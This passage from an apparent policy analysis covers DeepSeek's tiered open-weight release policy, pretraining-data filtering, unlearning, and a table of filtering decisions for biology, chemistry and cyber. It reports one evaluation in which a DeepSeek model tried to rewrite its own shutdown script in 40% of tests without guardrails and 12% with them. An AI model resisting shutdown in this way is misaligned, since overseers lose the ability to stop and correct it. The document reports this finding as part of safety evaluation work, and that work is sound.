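However, the comparison is relative, so a model in the lowest tier can still be dangerous if the strongest open-weight model is already past a threshold. DeepSeek also relies on expert judgment rather than numerical limits, so outsiders will find it hard to check how it places a model.

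DeepSeek tests models without the guardrails that run on its own servers, because people who download the weights do not get those guardrails. Testing with guardrails can hide how a model behaves without them. In a recent evaluation by Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's guardrails and 12% with them.

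According to 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, DeepSeek also reviews the sources of its pretraining data and strictly cleans and filters the corpus. The article does not name the subjects it filters out. This is default filtering in the relevant sense if they include weapons knowledge, but not if they are only spam and personal data. 程 adds that for models in the middle tier, the company prioritizes mitigations that still work after release. Data filtering is one of the few such mitigations.

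But a developer has to filter the data long before it assigns the tier. *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that if DeepSeek judges the remaining risk unacceptable, it may pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability. Removing an ability from a finished model means unlearning, and the effects of unlearning rarely last.

DeepSeek could connect the two decisions by forecasting the tier before it freezes the corpus. This is easier than forecasting a threshold, because the score to beat belongs to a published model. Suppose the strongest open-weight model scores 45 on a virology test, and the planned model is expected to score 41 with a typical error of 8. The chance of reaching the middle tier is 31%. If rivals are likely to raise the best open score to 50 by the release date, that chance drops to 13%.

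DeepSeek sets the tier for each domain separately, so a biology filter could also move a model down a tier in biology without affecting its coding. That gives the company a commercial reason to filter, since it releases models in the lowest tier under standard procedures.

### The policy for each domain and release type

None of these developers is known to have filtered because of a forecast, though the decision rule does favour doing so in some cases, mainly for closed models close to a biological threshold. The table assumes that a developer of open-weight models tests the finished model and withholds it if it has crossed a threshold.

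| Domain | Release | Policy | Input it depends on most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Closed | Forecast-triggered: broad filter above a p of about 43%, or 25% with a restored version for vetted users. No filter for a threshold the model would far exceed | p, and how far past the threshold the unfiltered model would land |
| Biology | Open-weight | Default if the model could be the first open-weight one to cross (p* of 5% to 21%, depending on the tests). Forecast-triggered if several comparable ones already have | L, above all the chance of an attack |
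| Chemistry | Closed | Neither, unless a biology filter is already running and p is above about 67% | C, because of industry and teaching |
| Chemistry | Open-weight | Narrow filter whenever the biology filter runs and p is above about 11% | Whether the biology filter already exists |
| Cyber | Closed | Neither: classifiers, verified access for defenders and no practice on cyber tasks | e, which would have to reach about 0.29 |
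| Cyber | Open-weight | Neither: worst-case tests, and private weights if the model crosses | e, and how many crossings the tests catch |
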